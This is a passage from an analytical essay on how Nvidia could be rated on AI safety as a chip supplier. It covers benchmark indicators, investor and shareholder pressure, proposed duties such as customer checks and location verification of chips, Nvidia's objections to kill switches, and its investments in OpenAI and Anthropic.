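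That would be a reasonable first step in assessing the safety of a chip. The alliance gave no credit for it, because the indicator concerns the board's review of business strategy and it wasn't clear whether the evaluations reach the board. The scoresheet therefore doesn't show what the team has found or whether Nvidia has ever changed a product as a result. The alliance published a newer edition in early 2026, from which Cole mentions Intel's results but not Nvidia's.

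The Digital Inclusion Benchmark selects companies by their influence, which suits Nvidia better than selecting them by how capable their models are. A company can qualify by having annual revenue of at least $30 billion, and Nvidia's revenue in its last quarter alone was almost four times that. If part of an indicator doesn't apply to a company, the alliance spreads that part's weight over the remaining parts instead of giving the company full marks. This avoids a problem in the study of the White House commitments, where Nvidia got four points for promises that the researchers considered inapplicable.

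But AI counts for very little in the total. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) has one indicator on ethical AI, with five elements:

- the company has AI principles;
- it commits to following a regional or international framework;
- its principles include respect for human rights;
- it assesses how the AI systems it develops or uses affect human rights;
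- it discloses how it governs AI.

Ethical AI is one of three indicators in an area worth 16% of the total. If the three count equally, it is worth about 5.3 points out of 100, and each element about 1.1. None of the elements requires a company to test for dangerous capabilities or check its customers. The fourth comes closest, but it covers only systems the company "develops or uses". For Nvidia, that means Nemotron and its internal tools, not the models OpenAI or xAI trains on Nvidia's chips.

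The fourth element is the hardest to meet. It requires a company to identify the people its AI could affect, consult them and keep monitoring the effects, according to the guidance on Wikirate, a site that publishes data on companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that none of the 200 companies did this and only 24 explained how they govern AI. The Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* page puts Telefónica first in 2026, with 84.3, and Telia tenth, with 55.6. Five of the top ten are telecoms companies based in Europe, which suggests how different this ranking is from one of AI developers.

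### Investors' questions about customers

The World Benchmarking Alliance also convenes the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, through which 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion question technology companies about AI. The coalition's progress report, *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), names Nvidia and AMD among the most conspicuous chip companies that did not engage with the investors. Of the 76 companies the investors approached, 52 had responded in some way since 2022, including TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia did, however, give the alliance feedback on its benchmark research.

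Some companies, including chipmakers, told the investors that the final uses of AI were not a core part of their business. One unnamed semiconductor company argued that its role was only to provide efficient, fast and reliable hardware to companies that develop AI.

The coalition's report partly accepts this view. The risks it lists for chip designers come from the AI they use in their own work, such as poorly tested software that introduces faults into a chip, and not from the models their customers train. But it suggests that chip companies could agree on expectations for their buyers through trade bodies, and points to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which published ethical guidelines on surveillance and policing in 2021.

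Nvidia's shareholders have asked more directly about its customers. In a proposal recorded in *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION* by PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, they requested an independent report on how Nvidia checks its customers' use of products with surveillance and AI capabilities. They withdrew the proposal, possibly because Nvidia had offered them something or because they expected to lose. In another proposal, recorded in PRI's *Rationale for Engaging in Military Sales at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, shareholders argued that companies and executives can be liable under humanitarian law for assisting people who commit abuses.

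ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly faith-based investors, lists a 2026 proposal to Nvidia on AI, conflict zones and military contracts. The proposal doesn't seem to have reached a vote, since Boardroom Alpha (2026) doesn't mention it among the shareholder proposals at that year's annual meeting. The subject is a concern for Nvidia, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links to a report on an investigation alleging that technology firms enabled mass surveillance in China.

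Shareholders voted on a similar question about the climate. Green Century's *Shareholders Call for NVIDIA to Report Carbon Costs of AI* (2026) reports that 18% of votes in June 2026 supported asking Nvidia to disclose the emissions from customers' use of its products. Climate accounting already has a category for such emissions. The customer who burns the fuel or buys the electricity reports them too, so a manufacturer that reports them does not accept sole blame.

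Nvidia could publish something similar about AI. It could state what share of its chips goes to frontier model developers, in which countries, and how many of those developers have published a safety framework. Nvidia can't see everything that happens on a chip after selling it, but it knows who its largest customers are.

### Possible duties of a chip supplier

A safety standard for chip suppliers could include checking customers, tracing resale, reporting diversion and verifying where chips are. Most proposals for these duties come from people who want to stop smuggling to China. Some of the proposals would also help a government find out who can train a frontier model.

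**Checking customers** means finding out who controls a buyer, where it will install the chips and what it wants them for. US export rules already forbid a seller from making a sale it knows will break them, and official guidance tells exporters to investigate warning signs. Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird proposed stronger checks by exporters of AI chips in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023). These checks concern prohibited destinations, users and uses, so they don't require Nvidia to find out whether an American laboratory tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

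A supplier would need to ask that only of its largest customers. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. If a developer achieves 40% of that, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A developer using newer, faster chips would need fewer, but still thousands. A smuggler may buy far fewer at a time, so checks designed to find frontier developers would miss many smugglers.

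**Tracing resale** could involve a registry that links each chip's serial number to its current owner, which Grunewald and Aird also recommended. US export rules apply to many re-exports, so a foreign reseller can break US law, but this doesn't make the original seller keep a record of every later owner. The registry does not appear to have become law. It would need physical inspections, because a reseller willing to smuggle chips will also be willing to lie about where they are.

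**Reporting diversion** means telling the authorities when chips end up with the wrong user or in the wrong place. Companies can already disclose their own export violations voluntarily, which may reduce the penalty. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would in its original form require exporters to report promptly any credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Raters would have to interpret the number of reports carefully, since a company that investigates thoroughly will probably find more diversion than one that doesn't look.

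**Verifying location** is the main purpose of the Chip Security Act. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a key proposal for enforcing export controls. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away.

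A fast reply to a server in Frankfurt therefore proves that the chip isn't in Shanghai, but a slow reply proves very little because the network may be congested. The method also can't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company that rents a computer in Malaysia over the internet would pass the location check, as would a developer in California training a dangerous model.

The Chip Security Act was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes it as one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

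### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia objects most strongly to features that would let someone else control a customer's chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in the company blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such features would create a single point of failure for hackers and hostile states to exploit. He did not object to software that monitors a chip with the user's knowledge and consent.

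A strong argument against a remote shut-off is that hospitals and banks run AI on Nvidia's chips, so anyone who stole the means to disable them could do enormous damage. Foreign governments would also have good reason to avoid chips that Washington could switch off.

The argument is weaker against location checks. A chip that answers a timing test reveals roughly where it is but doesn't give anyone control over it. As introduced, the Chip Security Act required location verification but not a shut-off, and let companies use software, firmware or hardware for it. Location checks still carry some security risk, because spies would be interested in a database showing where the most powerful computers are, and any added feature can contain bugs.

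People also disagree about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in the checks being feasible, and he said Nvidia never put the statement in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

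Nvidia's later conduct gives Foster's account some support. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia introduced it a year earlier as a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips.

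The new rule is useful but covers only some of Nvidia's customers. The largest cloud operators accounted for about 56% of data centre sales last quarter. If that group includes no neoclouds, the rule can apply to at most 44% of sales, and probably much less, since that 44% includes American neoclouds and other businesses. The rule also works best on customers who cooperate. A smuggler could leave the software off, although Nvidia would at least know from the missing report which chips to ask about.

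Nvidia has shown that it considers location checks practical for customers it can hold to a contract, but not that the checks would work against an owner determined to defeat them. That problem is harder and matters most for smuggling.

According to IANS, Nvidia trusts Congress, working with the administration, to "establish appropriate limits" on which chips can go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Jensen Huang said Nvidia was expanding its safeguards to "protect American technology and sustain America's ability to compete and lead". IANS calls him chief executive, although Xinhua had reported in November that he had stepped down. The statement came two days before he was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on export controls.

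There is a good case for leaving foreign policy to elected governments, and few people would want a chip company to decide which countries may have advanced AI. But Nvidia can't treat the law as wholly outside its influence while its trade association opposes a bill to strengthen it.

Export law also mainly restricts where chips go and who may receive them, which leaves out most of what AI safety raters care about. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in its 2026 safety index, but that grade doesn't affect how many chips xAI may buy in the US. Nvidia could comply with export law and still sell a developer the chips it needs to train a dangerous model.

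Nvidia is also looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and is creating a senior post for intelligence and national security. These appointments could give export compliance the independence that SaferAI found missing from Nvidia's management of AI risk. They wouldn't improve Nvidia's SaferAI score unless the new officers also had authority over the risks from models.

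### Responsibility for what customers build

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) quotes Nvidia's human rights policy, which endorses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, a company should try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, including those with customers, even if it did not contribute to the harm. What it should do depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other company's behavior.

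By that standard, Nvidia can't dismiss a harm just because a customer caused it. But the principles don't make Nvidia as responsible as the customer, and a general-purpose chip is only distantly connected to any particular misuse. The same rack can train a model that finds cancer drugs and one that designs toxins. Nvidia usually can't see which kind a customer is training, and most people would not want it to inspect customers' private data to find out.

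Nvidia's position differs from that of an electricity company, which could make the same defence and isn't rated on AI safety. Relatively few customers buy enough chips to train a frontier model, and Nvidia deals with many of them directly. It also dominates the market, which gives it more leverage than an ordinary supplier. It has the least leverage over companies such as Google and Amazon, which have their own chips.

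Rating Nvidia on its customers' results would be a mistake. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic far above xAI. If a rater averaged the grades of Nvidia's customers, Nvidia's grade would rise when Anthropic bought more chips and fall when xAI did, even if Nvidia treated both companies the same. Nvidia could also claim credit for every useful medicine discovered on its hardware. Wang and colleagues already gave Nvidia a point for research on health and climate, but Nvidia did that research itself.

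It would be fairer to judge Nvidia on what it knew, what it could reasonably have checked and what it did next. A supplier deserves little blame if a buyer deceives it despite careful checks, but much more if it keeps delivering chips, software and technical support after credible evidence of serious misuse. A rater could examine this conduct without deciding how much of each model's harm to attribute to the chip.

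A supplier with such duties could also gain too much power. Nvidia develops its own models, so it could use a safety test it wrote for customers as an excuse to hold back competitors. Smaller laboratories would be most at risk, because they can't design their own chips. An independent body should therefore write the criteria, and customers who are refused chips should be able to appeal. This would fit Wang and colleagues' proposal for separate commitments at each layer of the supply chain.

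### Investments in AI laboratories

Nvidia also invests in some of its customers, which makes it harder to describe as only a supplier. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. That November, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia hardware. Both figures were upper limits, and a letter of intent is not a final contract, so the announcements don't show how much Nvidia eventually paid.

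Investing in a laboratory gives Nvidia more responsibility to ask how the laboratory manages its risks. An investor profits from the laboratory's growth as well as from chip sales, and can often negotiate for information that an ordinary supplier would not receive. But Nvidia does not develop the laboratory's models, and a minority shareholder may have no board seat and no right to see safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also both have other large backers.

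The investments may also make Nvidia less willing to act on what it learns. If it delayed a shipment because a laboratory had skipped an important test, it would lose the sale and could reduce the value of its own stake. Nvidia also holds stakes in competing laboratories, and a condition it imposed on only one of them could help the others.

Nvidia could reduce these problems by putting the same published conditions in every large investment agreement. It could require each laboratory to maintain a safety framework, allow outside testing before major releases and report serious incidents. The laboratory would agree to this before it received the money, when Nvidia has the most leverage. A rater could then check whether Nvidia had included and enforced the conditions, which would be much easier than tracing a particular harm to a particular chip.
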